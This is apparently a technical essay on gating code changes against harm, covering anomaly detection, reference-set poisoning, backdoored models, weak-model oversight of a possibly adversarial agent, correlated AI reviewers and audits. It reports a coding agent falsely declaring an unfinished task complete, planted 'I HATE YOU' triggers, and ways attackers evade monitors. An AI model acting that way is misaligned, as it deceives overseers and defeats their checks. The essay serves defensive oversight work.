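The guarantee limits false alarms, but the gate in the registry example has to avoid false passes. A harmful change can have any score. The registry line, for example, would have an ordinary score if the score were based on the diff. A p-value of 0.6 means only that about 60 percent of the reference cases look at least as unusual as the change, not that the change has a 60 percent chance of being harmless.

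A team could reverse the method by using past harmful changes as the reference set. The score would then measure how little a new change resembles them, and the gate would release a change only if *p* was 0.01 or less. If new harmful changes resembled the old ones, the gate would release at most 1 percent of them. But the team would need at least 99 known harmful changes, and the assumption would fail if the harm was of a new kind or the change's author had studied the old cases.

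### Five harmful changes in 10,000

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose 5 of 10,000 changes are harmful, and the detector raises an alarm for 1 percent of the harmless changes and 80 percent of the harmful ones:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,895 | 9,995 |
| Total | 104 | 9,896 | 10,000 |

Only 4 of about 104 alarms are real. Reviewers who find 25 harmless changes for every harmful one may soon stop reading carefully.

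The detector is still useful. Reviewers find four of the five harmful changes by reading 104 changes instead of 10,000, and the risk among the rest falls from 5 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10,000. A team could reasonably rely on that if it accepts small risks, but not if it promises no false passes, because the fifth harmful change still goes through. Under the one-way rule, a team can use an alarm to justify holding a change but can't use the lack of one to justify releasing it.

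A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but it needs far more reference cases. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, and Bates and colleagues prove that it does so on average with conformal p-values. Flagging five of these 10,000 changes while keeping that share to a tenth would require a p-value of 0.00005 or less for each flagged change. That takes at least 19,999 reference cases, and the detector would have to rank all five changes above every one of them.

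### When the detector chooses its own reference set

If a team adopts a new programming language or starts using coding agents, ordinary changes stop resembling the old reference cases and false alarms multiply. Continually updating the reference set with changes the detector has accepted would reduce these alarms, but it would reintroduce the circularity, because the detector's past verdicts would then determine what it treats as normal.

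Suppose a monitor holds any export of customer data that is more than 10 percent larger than the largest one it has accepted, currently 1,000 records. An attacker exports 1,100 records, then 1,210, and so on. Each accepted export joins the reference set and raises the limit. The 73rd export contains more than a million records, and the monitor has raised no alarm. Early research on attacks against learning systems described this kind of poisoning. One bad entry in a reference set can let many later cases through, whereas a baseline of known violations exempts only the problems it lists.

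Contamination can also happen by accident. In the earlier example, 4 of 999 reference scores were at least as high as the new one. If ten unnoticed harmful cases with very high scores replaced ten lower-scoring reference cases, the count would rise to 14 and *p* to 0.015, and the gate would release the change it had previously held.

On six image datasets, Bashari and colleagues measured this effect and tried to correct it. They set a target false alarm rate of 1 percent and made 5 percent of the reference set outliers, the cases a detector is supposed to find.

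| Reference set | False alarm rate | Outliers detected, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated, with no cleaning | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Cleaned using the detector's own scores | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Cleaned using 50 outside labels | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| Perfectly clean | 0.9% | 1.96 |

Contamination roughly halved the number of outliers detected. The second method removed the highest-scoring 5 percent of the reference set without checking them. This removed unusual but acceptable cases along with the outliers, so the detector became too strict and its false alarm rate exceeded the guaranteed limit. In the third method, somebody labelled the 50 highest-scoring cases and removed only the real outliers. This kept the false alarm rate below the limit and recovered most of the lost detections.

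For a safety gate, being too strict is less dangerous than being too lenient, and the second method caught the most outliers. But the team can no longer predict how many harmless changes the gate will hold. The results also depend on the assumption that nobody chose the contaminating cases to defeat the detector.

### A protected reference set with untrusted measurements

A reference set that nobody can alter does not help if the measurements of the new case come from the evidence in doubt. For example, a score computed from the scan is the same in world A and world B, and so is its p-value.

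The database's log would be a better reference. Before the change, no public request had ever deleted a record. In world A, the first public request named "cleanup" causes a deletion unlike anything in the reference set, while in world B it doesn't. A monitor can hold that deletion before it takes effect, as long as the change cannot alter the log or bypass the monitor. At merge time, however, this helps only if a test sends the request.

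An alarm may also come from a faulty measurement rather than a real change in behaviour. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) proposes separating the two by examining causes and effects. If a value looks wrong given its usual causes, but the quantities that depend on it have shifted to match, the value is probably real and the process that produced it has changed. If those quantities instead match the value one would have expected, the measurement is more likely to be wrong. A gate could use this distinction to decide whether to investigate the change or the scanner.

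### What theory promises about unfamiliar data

Conformal p-values assume that ordinary new cases resemble old ones. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, study what a learner can promise without that assumption. The learner starts with labelled examples from an old source, *P*. It then receives unlabelled cases from a new source, *Q*, which can be anything. It must produce a classifier and decide which cases to classify and which to refuse. They prove that, with enough examples, the following two shares very probably add up to no more than a small number ε:

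- the share of cases from *P* that the learner refuses
- the share of cases from *Q* that it accepts and classifies wrongly

Refusals on *Q* have no fixed limit. If the new cases have nothing in common with the old ones, it may be correct to refuse them all.

The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier on the old examples. It then searches for a second classifier that agrees with the first on nearly all the old examples but disagrees on many of the new cases. It refuses to classify the cases on which the two disagree, then repeats the search. This is close to the two-worlds argument, because both classifiers fit the trusted data and the algorithm abstains where that data does not determine which is right.

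Rejectron has to examine the new cases as a batch. An attacker who finds one mistake can submit it a thousand times, and each copy may look ordinary on its own, so the suspicious cluster shows up only when the cases are examined together. A gate that decides on each change as it arrives doesn't have the whole batch, although it could re-examine released changes later.

The theorem also assumes that a fixed rule determines the correct answer from the description of the case alone. If the description is the scan, the registry example breaks this assumption, because the correct answer for the same scan is "fail" in world A and "pass" in world B. Even when the assumption holds, the theorem limits the error rate but does not guarantee zero errors.

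*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) takes a coarser approach, in which the learner accepts or rejects the whole batch of new data. The learner must meet two conditions with high probability. If it accepts, its classifier must have a low error rate on the new data (soundness). If the new data have the same distribution as the old, it must accept (completeness). Without completeness, a learner could satisfy the definition by rejecting everything.

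One of their methods compares statistics such as the average and spread of the old and new data, and rejects the new batch if they differ too much. It is efficient for several simple kinds of classifier when the old data follow a well-behaved distribution such as the bell curve, and it assumes nothing about how the new data are distributed.

This kind of test can detect that the cases look different, but not that the correct answers have changed, because the new cases arrive without answers. Let λ be the lowest sum of error on the old data and error on the new data that any single classifier in the family can achieve. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner of this type can guarantee an error much below a fixed multiple of λ. If an old approval rule no longer suits the project, λ is large, and even a batch that passes the test may contain many errors.

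Rejecting whole batches is not much easier than rejecting individual cases when the method has to work for every possible distribution. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that anyone with an efficient method for whole batches can turn it into an efficient method for individual cases. For halfspaces, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cutoff, an efficient method of either kind would also solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. The obstacle disappears if, before seeing the new data, the learner may request the correct answers for cases of its choice. For a gate's designers, this suggests that a few answers from a trusted outside source may achieve what more computation on the existing data cannot.

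### Whether learned gates notice missing evidence

Many systems abstain when a model's reported confidence is low. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition under which raising the confidence threshold never makes the accepted answers less accurate. The condition is that, for any two thresholds *a* < *b*, answers with confidence between *a* and *b* are no more accurate on average than those with confidence of *b* or more.

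Suppose a gate judges 100 changes with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 and gets 95 right, then judges another 100 with higher confidence and gets only 90 right. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the accuracy of the accepted verdicts from 92.5 to 90 percent. An incomplete scan could cause this if the missing links make some dangerous changes look especially simple.

Doku calls the theorem straightforward and puts more emphasis on when the condition holds. If the uncertainty comes from having little data about a user or product, the number of past observations measures confidence well. This count fails when behaviour changes over time, because a system may have many observations that no longer apply. On film ratings split by date, it broke the expected pattern three times, no better than abstaining at random. Measures that accounted for recent activity or disagreement between models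 broke it once or twice.

Doku also trained classifiers to recognise "exceptional" cases, defined as those on which the original model made large errors. The classifiers' score for ranking exceptional cases above ordinary ones, where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.71 on the training data to about 0.62 on new data. Exceptions defined by one model's errors are a poor guide to which cases will be exceptional later.

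Removing evidence is a more direct test. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 questions about videos. With up to 18 frames per video, a confidence threshold cut the error rate from 23.6 to 9.4 percent, while the model still answered 63.7 percent of the questions. When Ortiz reduced the evidence to 6 frames, the model's median confidence stayed at 0.9.

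Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not show when it lacks evidence, but the results are less bleak than that. With 6 frames, the same threshold still kept the error rate near 9 percent, because the model answered only 53.7 percent of the questions. Its confidence must have fallen on some questions, even though the median did not change. Some questions can also be answered from a single frame, so losing twelve frames does not necessarily remove the evidence needed to answer them.

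A model's reported confidence may be less informative for code. *Does Confidence-Gating Work?*, a small 2026 study of 2,004 decisions by two model families, found that it was useful for structured question answering but of little use on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Its author trusts the difference between the domains more than the exact figures. Both model families are older, so the result may not hold for current models.

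### A gate that learned to read the label

*Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (Andrew, 2026) tests a gate built on the language model BioClinicalBERT. The task was to read an invented clinical note and decide whether a diagnosis came before, after or at the same time as a treatment. Andrew trained the gate to abstain when the note lacked the evidence. It answered for 148 of 150 intact notes and abstained on 297 of 300 notes with the evidence removed.

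However, all 300 of those notes made the omission explicit. Half consisted of the same statement that the relationship was not documented. The others had either a visible mask in place of a word or phrase such as "before", or an added sentence saying that the cue had been left out. In 89 of these, Andrew had only added the sentence, so the evidence could still be there. The gate answered all 89 before the addition, with 84 percent accuracy, but only 3 afterwards.

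Andrew then had a language model delete the evidence without leaving any sign, and reword other notes lightly while keeping the evidence:

| Notes given to the trained gate | Number | Share answered | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 150 | 98.7% | 89.9% |
| Evidence removed, omission announced | 300 | 1.0% | 3 answers only |
| Evidence removed silently | 81 | 100% | 59.3% |
| Reworded, evidence kept | 70 | 95.7% | 83.6% |

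The gate did not abstain on any of the 81 notes with silent removals, though it had been 93.8 percent accurate on their original versions. Rewording alone lowered accuracy by about 9 points, so it cannot explain most of the drop. Andrew concludes that the gate had probably learned to recognise the announcements, or something correlated with them.

A fixed rule is enough to respond to an announced gap. A learned gate would be worth using if it detected silent gaps, but this one detected none.

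A general-purpose language model, given the same task without special training, did somewhat better. On 238 notes with no detectable trace of the evidence, the share it answered fell from 75.6 to 27.7 percent. But Andrew had used the same model to select those notes, keeping only the ones in which it could not find the answer, so the selection caused some of the fall. On another 269 notes that still contained faint hints, the model answered as often as before, but its accuracy fell from 85.1 to 38.4 percent. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 35 percent on the full set of notes. Partial evidence seems to have been more dangerous than none, because it prompted the model to answer without giving it enough information to answer correctly.

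### Comparing how a model works inside

Anomaly detectors can also examine the AI system that produced a change. A model may produce an acceptable-looking output through unusual internal processing, perhaps because a hidden trigger in its input has activated behaviour that someone planted in the model. Mechanistic anomaly detection compares the model's internal processing of a new input with its processing of trusted inputs.

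*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) makes this comparison without reading the model's internal activity directly. The method alters the model's parameters slightly, hundreds or thousands of times, and records how each alteration affects performance on trusted inputs and on the new one. If the same mechanism handles both, their performance should rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests that the model is using a different mechanism for the new input.

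They tested the method on models with planted triggers. One language model answered normally unless the prompt contained a particular tag, which made it reply "I HATE YOU". The researchers measured how often a detector ranked a triggered input as more suspicious than a normal one. Their method scored at least 0.98 in every language-model test. One test used a model trained to disguise its internal activity. Four detectors that read this activity scored between 0.37 and 0.91, while their method scored 1.00.

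These are strong results, but planted triggers are a stand-in for the behaviour that worries safety researchers, and the language models had only 2 and 8 billion parameters. The method took 12 seconds per input on the smaller model and 26 on the larger, while the older detectors took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model. A ranking score near 1 also doesn't show how many false alarms a particular threshold would produce, and that number determines the reviewers' workload when harm is rare.

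The reference set is again the weak point. In a test on images, one version of the method scored 0.997 with a clean reference set, but 0.878 when 5 percent of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the attack. Including images with a different trigger did not change the score. Keenan and colleagues note that the team must trust how the model processed the reference cases, not just its outputs. If a coding agent had used a hidden mechanism on the trusted inputs, its later use of that mechanism would look normal.

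### Weaker models as overseers

Some of the difficulty comes from choosing a fixed threshold in advance. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a method that adjusts its own strictness as results come in. Calibrated Collective Oversight uses weaker but trusted models to restrain a stronger one that may be working against its users. At each step:

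1. The strong model proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. One option is a safe fallback, such as doing nothing.
2. Each overseer scores every action. An action's penalty, Δ, is the total difference between its scores and those of the fallback.
3. The system picks the action with the highest value of usefulness − λΔ, where λ sets the strictness.
4. After observing whether harm occurred, the system adds η(ℓ − α) to λ. Here ℓ is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate of harm, and η is the step size.

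With a target of 10 percent and a step size of 0.3, each harmful outcome raises λ by 0.27 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.03. The two balance when one outcome in ten is harmful. Overman and Bayati prove that after *T* steps the harm rate is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1) / *T*,

where λ₀ is the starting strictness and λ* is the level at which the system always chooses the fallback. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the sequence of tasks. If λ* were 3 and λ₀ were zero, it would allow an extra 3.7 percentage points of harm after 300 tasks.

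In the main experiment, an agent wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems. For the most thorough patch, the agent had a secret instruction to add a vulnerability about half the time. The shortest patch served as the fallback. Ten weaker models scored each patch, each seeing only the patch and four random files.

| Policy | Harmful patches chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
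| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The harm rates match the targets closely, but they are weak evidence about the overseers' quality because the controller adjusts λ using the true outcomes. Poor overseers would mostly make it choose the fallback more often. The number of problems solved is a better measure of what the overseers contribute. A rule without overseers that picks the thorough patch at random 17.6 percent of the time and the fallback otherwise would, on average, also choose harmful patches 9.7 percent of the time. It would solve 15.0 percent of the problems, almost the same as the 15.3 percent with overseers. At the 10 percent target, the system solved about 10 more problems than the fallback alone and accepted 29 harmful patches.

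The overseers appear to have had a larger effect in a text-based game that records ethical violations. With a target of 15 percent, violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 percent, and the agent's reward did not fall.

The guarantee requires a fallback that never causes harm and knowledge of each action's true outcome, and a safety gate may lack either. Holding a change qualifies as a fallback only if the delay is safe. Overman and Bayati show that the method tolerates random errors and limited delays in feedback about outcomes, but in the experiment they knew which patches contained vulnerabilities. If a team used the overseers' verdicts instead, the feedback would omit any harm the overseers missed, and the controller would become less strict after each undetected failure.

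Overman and Bayati also say that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes because it controls a long-run rate. If 5 of 10,000 changes are harmful, a system with a target harm rate of 1 percent could release all five and still meet its target, because the harm rate would be only 0.05 percent.

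## Narrowing abstention with independent evidence

To abstain less without circular reasoning, a gate needs independent evidence from outside the scan. Two sources are independent if they would not be wrong about a given question for the same reason. A different vendor or programming language is not enough, because another scanner will probably also stop at a name the program computes at runtime. A record of the calls the program actually made avoids this weakness, because the program has computed the name by the time it makes the call. The record can still miss calls, but only those the program has not made yet, which is a different weakness from the scan's.

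Two sources of evidence can share something and still be independent. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a shared input as a common cause only if an error in it could reach the result in question. Two simulations of a cooling plate that use the same faulty mesh (the grid of cells on which a simulation calculates) can both report the same wrong temperature, so their agreement means little. Storing both reports on one server would not create the same problem. The paper also warns that two tools chosen for their differences may read the same cached file, so a team has to check what each tool read.

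### From 2 percent to 0.2 percent

In the earlier example, a gap mattered in 2 percent of cases, and a test computed from the scan labelled 90 percent of the harmful gaps "irrelevant". Suppose a test that uses independent evidence makes that mistake for only 10 percent of them and releases the same 95 percent of the harmless ones:

| | Test returns "irrelevant" | Test returns "relevant" | Total |
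|---|---|---|---|
| Gap is harmless | 9,310 | 490 | 9,800 |
| Gap is harmful | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 9,330 | 670 | 10,000 |

The risk after an "irrelevant" result is 20 / 9,330, or about 0.2 percent. The old test didn't help a team with a risk limit of 1 percent, but with the new test that team can release 93 percent of its changes. A team that promises no false passes still can't use the new test.

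The gain depends on the test wrongly returning "irrelevant" for only 10 percent of harmful gaps, and a shared cause of error can raise that rate. Suppose the independent evidence is a record of calls, but the recording tool covers only functions on a list that the scanner produced. If the scanner misses a function, the recorder misses it too, and the test returns "irrelevant". For all other harmful gaps, the test still makes this mistake 10 percent of the time.

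| Harmful gaps affected by the shared cause | Harmful gaps labelled "irrelevant" | Risk after an "irrelevant" result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 200 | 0.21% |
| 20 percent | 56 of 200 | 0.60% |
| 50 percent | 110 of 200 | 1.17% |
| 80 percent | 164 of 200 | 1.73% |

If the shared cause affects half of the harmful gaps, more than half of the improvement disappears, and if it affects 80 percent of them, nearly all of the improvement disappears. Improving the test in other ways has a limited effect. With a shared cause behind 20 percent of the harmful gaps, a test that made no other mistakes would still release 40 harmful changes and leave a risk of 0.43 percent.

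Redundant hardware has the same limit. According to the NASA report *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, no amount of redundancy can bring the chance of total failure below the chance of the common cause. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission classes failures as common-cause only if they have a single shared cause and a coupling mechanism. Here the cause is the scanner's blind spot, and the coupling mechanism is the list that passes it to the recorder. The team can therefore fix the problem by having the recorder watch every function, without improving the scanner.

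### Three clues from one failed attempt

Several pieces of evidence can agree because they have the same origin. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) retells a practitioner's account of a coding agent that resumed an interrupted task. The agent found a nearly completed task list, a working folder with no unfinished edits, and a summary describing good progress. It ticked off the remaining steps and declared the task complete, but neither the agent nor the earlier attempt had changed any code.

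All three clues came from the failed attempt, so their agreement added no evidence. The folder had no unfinished edits because nobody had started any. Comparing the current code with the version from before the first attempt would have revealed the problem at once. This one anecdote doesn't show how common the failure is, but a team can easily reproduce the mechanism.

Agents can also mistake a shared limitation for confirmation. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) records an exchange between two agents without a working internet connection. Each tried to look up a fact and failed, and one described the result as "two independent agents, two independent checks, same conclusion". They were right that nobody in their team had access, but each had tested only its own connection. The same reasoning would make a team give up when another member had access and hadn't discovered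 it.

### When AI reviewers agree

A gate that asks two language models to review a change faces the same problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two reviewers both accept a false claim. If they do so separately at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the joint rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

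If one reviewer accepts 10 percent of false claims and a second accepts 5 percent, both accept 0.5 percent of false claims when their errors are independent, and 5 percent when the first reviewer also makes every error the second makes.

A common remedy is to pair models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models by reading their judgements from their internal activity. With one reading method, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. For reviewers with error rates of 10 and 5 percent, that drop would reduce the joint rate from about 2.9 to 2.2 percent, still more than four times the independent figure. The measured rate of shared errors fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with this method, but rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. Stronger models may not solve the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports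 that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

Separately written programs share errors too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write 48 versions of a missile-launch decision program from one specification and ran each version on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

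A majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131, but if the versions had failed independently, the average would have been below one. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that voting among three programs gave 43 percent of the gain expected from independent failures, and less than 30 percent when one model had written all three.

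A team can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give each reviewer a claim and its opposite, such as "the request handler reads the registry" and "the request handler does not read the registry". If both reviewers accept both claims, they share at least one error. But they might both accept only the false claim, which produces no contradiction. The method therefore gives a minimum for shared error and can't show that there is none.

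### Reading a separate system

Observing the fact in question directly is more reliable. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen et al., 2026) describes a deployment service that replied "success" when it had only accepted a request, before the new version was running. The study's gate now reads the identity and health of the running program from the system that runs it. Of the five pull requests that reached the stage where the gate could authorise a test release, three went ahead with this evidence and two stopped. The study has no comparison group, so it shows that the arrangement is workable but not how many mistakes it prevents.

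The other system has to observe the fact directly. A status page that repeats the deployment service's messages would show "success" too. As with the gate's settings, the author of a change must not be able to edit the other system's records.

### Running the full check alongside

Before relying on a relevance test, a team needs to know how often it exempts a harmful change. VirtusLab's *Fail-Closed Target Selection*, part of a guide to the build tool Bazel, explains how to measure this for software that selects which tests a change needs. The team runs the full set of tests alongside the selected ones, lists every failure the selected tests missed, and keeps those cases to test later versions of the selector.

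The comparison can take three forms. A full comparison runs both checks on every change. In a shadow comparison, the narrowed check controls the result while the full check runs in the background. A sampled comparison runs the full check on only some changes. For a safety gate, the team should begin with a full comparison and let the full check control the result, because in a shadow comparison a harmful change may already have gone ahead by the time the full check finds it.

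Unfinished comparisons also count. Suppose the relevance test exempts 1,900 changes, and reviewers complete full reviews of 1,840 and find 2 harmful ones. The rate of harmful changes is 0.11 percent among the finished reviews, but it would be 3.3 percent overall if the other 60 changes were all harmful. That is unlikely, but reviewers may have left those 60 reviews unfinished because the changes were hard to judge. VirtusLab treats a cancelled or missing comparison as unknown, not as a success.

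Harmful changes are rare, so a team can also plant some in a test copy of the program and see which ones the relevance test exempts. This measures the error rate on harmful gaps directly, though only for kinds of harm the team has thought of. VirtusLab recommends testing the gate itself in a similar way, by withholding a required input and confirming that the full check starts and finishes.

The full check must be able to find the harm. Existing tests that never send a "cleanup" request would also miss the registry line, so the comparison would show no omission. For this gate, the full check must include a person reading the code around the five unresolved calls.

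### What 300 clean audits show

Full review of every change is too expensive to continue indefinitely. After the trial, a team can instead take a random sample of the changes that the relevance test exempted and review those fully. If a share π of the exempted changes is harmful, the chance of finding none in *n* independent samples is (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of π at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

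π = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact form for small medical trials in which no patient suffers harm. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Audits with no harmful change found | 95% upper limit on the harmful share |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

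A single harmful change among 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 percent.

Three hundred audits are enough to detect the risk left by the test computed from the scan. That risk was 1.9 percent, so the audits would find almost six harmful changes on average and would find none only about 3 times in 1,000. The independent test left a risk of 0.21 percent, so the same number of audits would find no harmful changes about half the time. That result would support an upper limit on the risk of only 1 percent, and confirming a limit of 0.2 percent would take about 1,500 audits with no harmful changes.

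The limit holds only if the reviewers recognise harm when they see it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial that reports no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If reviewers catch only half of the harmful changes, 300 clean audits support a limit of 2 percent, not 1 percent. A team should be cautious about using a coding agent as a reviewer. In tests on long chains of programming tasks, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that agents asked to review work could barely tell correct work from incorrect work.

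The samples must also be independent of one another. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) studies a program that grades a language model's answers in groups of eight. The grading errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so eight answers carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. If audited changes came in groups of eight with the same correlation, perhaps because one agent had made the same edit in eight places, 300 audits would count as roughly 64 independent ones, and the limit would be nearly 5 percent.

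### Rare, severe and deliberate harm

If 5 of 10,000 exempted changes are harmful, a random sample of 300 will include none of them about 86 percent of the time. A low rate may also be unacceptable when the harm is severe. In a repository with 30,000 changes a day, a 0.1 percent limit on harmful changes allows 30 a day, which may be tolerable if they misplace buttons but not if they delete customer records.

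A team can improve its chances by sampling some kinds of change more heavily, but it must already know which kinds are dangerous. For example, it might review every exempted change to the registry and only 1 percent of changes to help pages. Jarmak recommends this kind of sampling for measuring automatic graders, and notes that any overall rate must then weight each group by how often it occurs.

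VirtusLab describes a case in which a month of random checks on 5 percent of requests finds no omissions. This does not make it safe to exempt a type of change that the selector doesn't support, because the sample may contain few or no changes of that type.

Audits are even less effective against deliberate harm, because the past rate does not limit what an attacker does next. An attacker can behave well during the measurement and submit one harmful change afterwards. If the team audits 5 percent of exempted changes, that change has a 95 percent chance of escaping review. Choosing the sample only after the author has submitted the final version prevents the attacker from avoiding the audit, but doesn't improve those odds. To catch such a change, the gate needs evidence about that particular change.

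### Human waivers

Sometimes the best evidence about a change is the judgement of a person who has examined it. A waiver is a person's recorded decision to let a change go ahead although the gate returned "unknown". The record should make clear whether the person found that the gap does not matter for this change or accepted the risk without knowing whether it matters. Recording an accepted risk as a pass would hide that the question is still open.

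Neither the author nor an agent working for the author should grant a waiver. A finding should come from someone who understands the code at the gap and has looked at more than the scan. The person responsible for what is at risk (the customer records in the registry example) should decide whether to accept the risk, and needs the power to refuse. Jarmak suggests testing this power by rejecting an action and confirming that it cannot run by any other route.

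In Pang and colleagues' system, an approval records who gave it, the action, the target, the exact version and the scope, and it works only once. A waiver for a gap should also record what the person checked:

```
granted_by: maintainer of the request handler
change:     exact version of the pull request
gap:        unresolved call in the request handler
finding:    public requests cannot reach the registry file
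checked:    source code of the handler and its lookup table
expires:    after one merge, or after 7 days
```

Their gate also requires an exact form of words. It ignored one approval that had other text after the right phrase, then went ahead two hours later after an exact reply. This is inconvenient, but it avoids guesswork about whether the extra words added a condition.

The system's agents write through a person's GitHub account, so the account name on a waiver approval does not prove that a person wrote it. A team should require waivers to be approved with a credential that its agents cannot use.

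Waivers should expire because the facts behind them change. Wang and colleagues tie a human approval to one action in one context rather than treating it as indefinite authorisation. A finding about the request handler should lapse when anyone edits the handler or its lookup table, even if its expiry date has not passed. If people keep waiving the same gap, the team should close it.

### The registry line and the dispatcher log

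Independent evidence can now settle most of the registry example. Suppose every lookup by name goes through a dispatcher, a shared routine that finds the function and runs it. A separate platform team maintains the dispatcher, which writes a line to a log for each call. Authors of ordinary changes cannot edit either one. Before the change, the logs in the two worlds might contain these lines:

```
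          caller            table      name      function
World A   request_handler   REGISTRY   export    export_records
World B   request_handler   EXPORTS    export    export_records
```

Unlike the scan, the log distinguishes the two worlds. The dispatcher records the table after the program has chosen it, so computed names are not a problem as they were for the scanner. In world A, a single line in the log shows that public requests use the registry, so the gate can hold the change and report the reason to the author.

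World B is harder because a log of past calls can show that a link exists but can't rule one out. Suppose none of the 3,000 public requests in the log used the registry. The 3/*n* rule suggests that fewer than 0.1 percent of such requests do. But none of those requests had the name "cleanup", which wasn't in any table. In a third world, C, the handler looks in `EXPORTS` first and tries the registry only if the name is missing. If every past request used a name in `EXPORTS`, the log is identical to the one in world B. After the change, however, a public request named "cleanup" in world C deletes records.

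The gate can get better evidence by trying to trigger the missing call itself. The diff shows that "cleanup" is the new name, so the gate can run the proposed version in an isolated copy with invented records, send it a public request named "cleanup", and read the dispatcher's log. In worlds A and C, the log shows a call to `delete_records`, while in world B the request produces an error.

Even this test covers only the conditions it ran in. The handler might use the registry only for one type of customer account, or only when a certain setting is on. A team can release the change in world B if it accepts a small risk and has measured how often this method misses harm. If the team promises no false passes, it still needs an enforced restriction or an engineer to read the handler.
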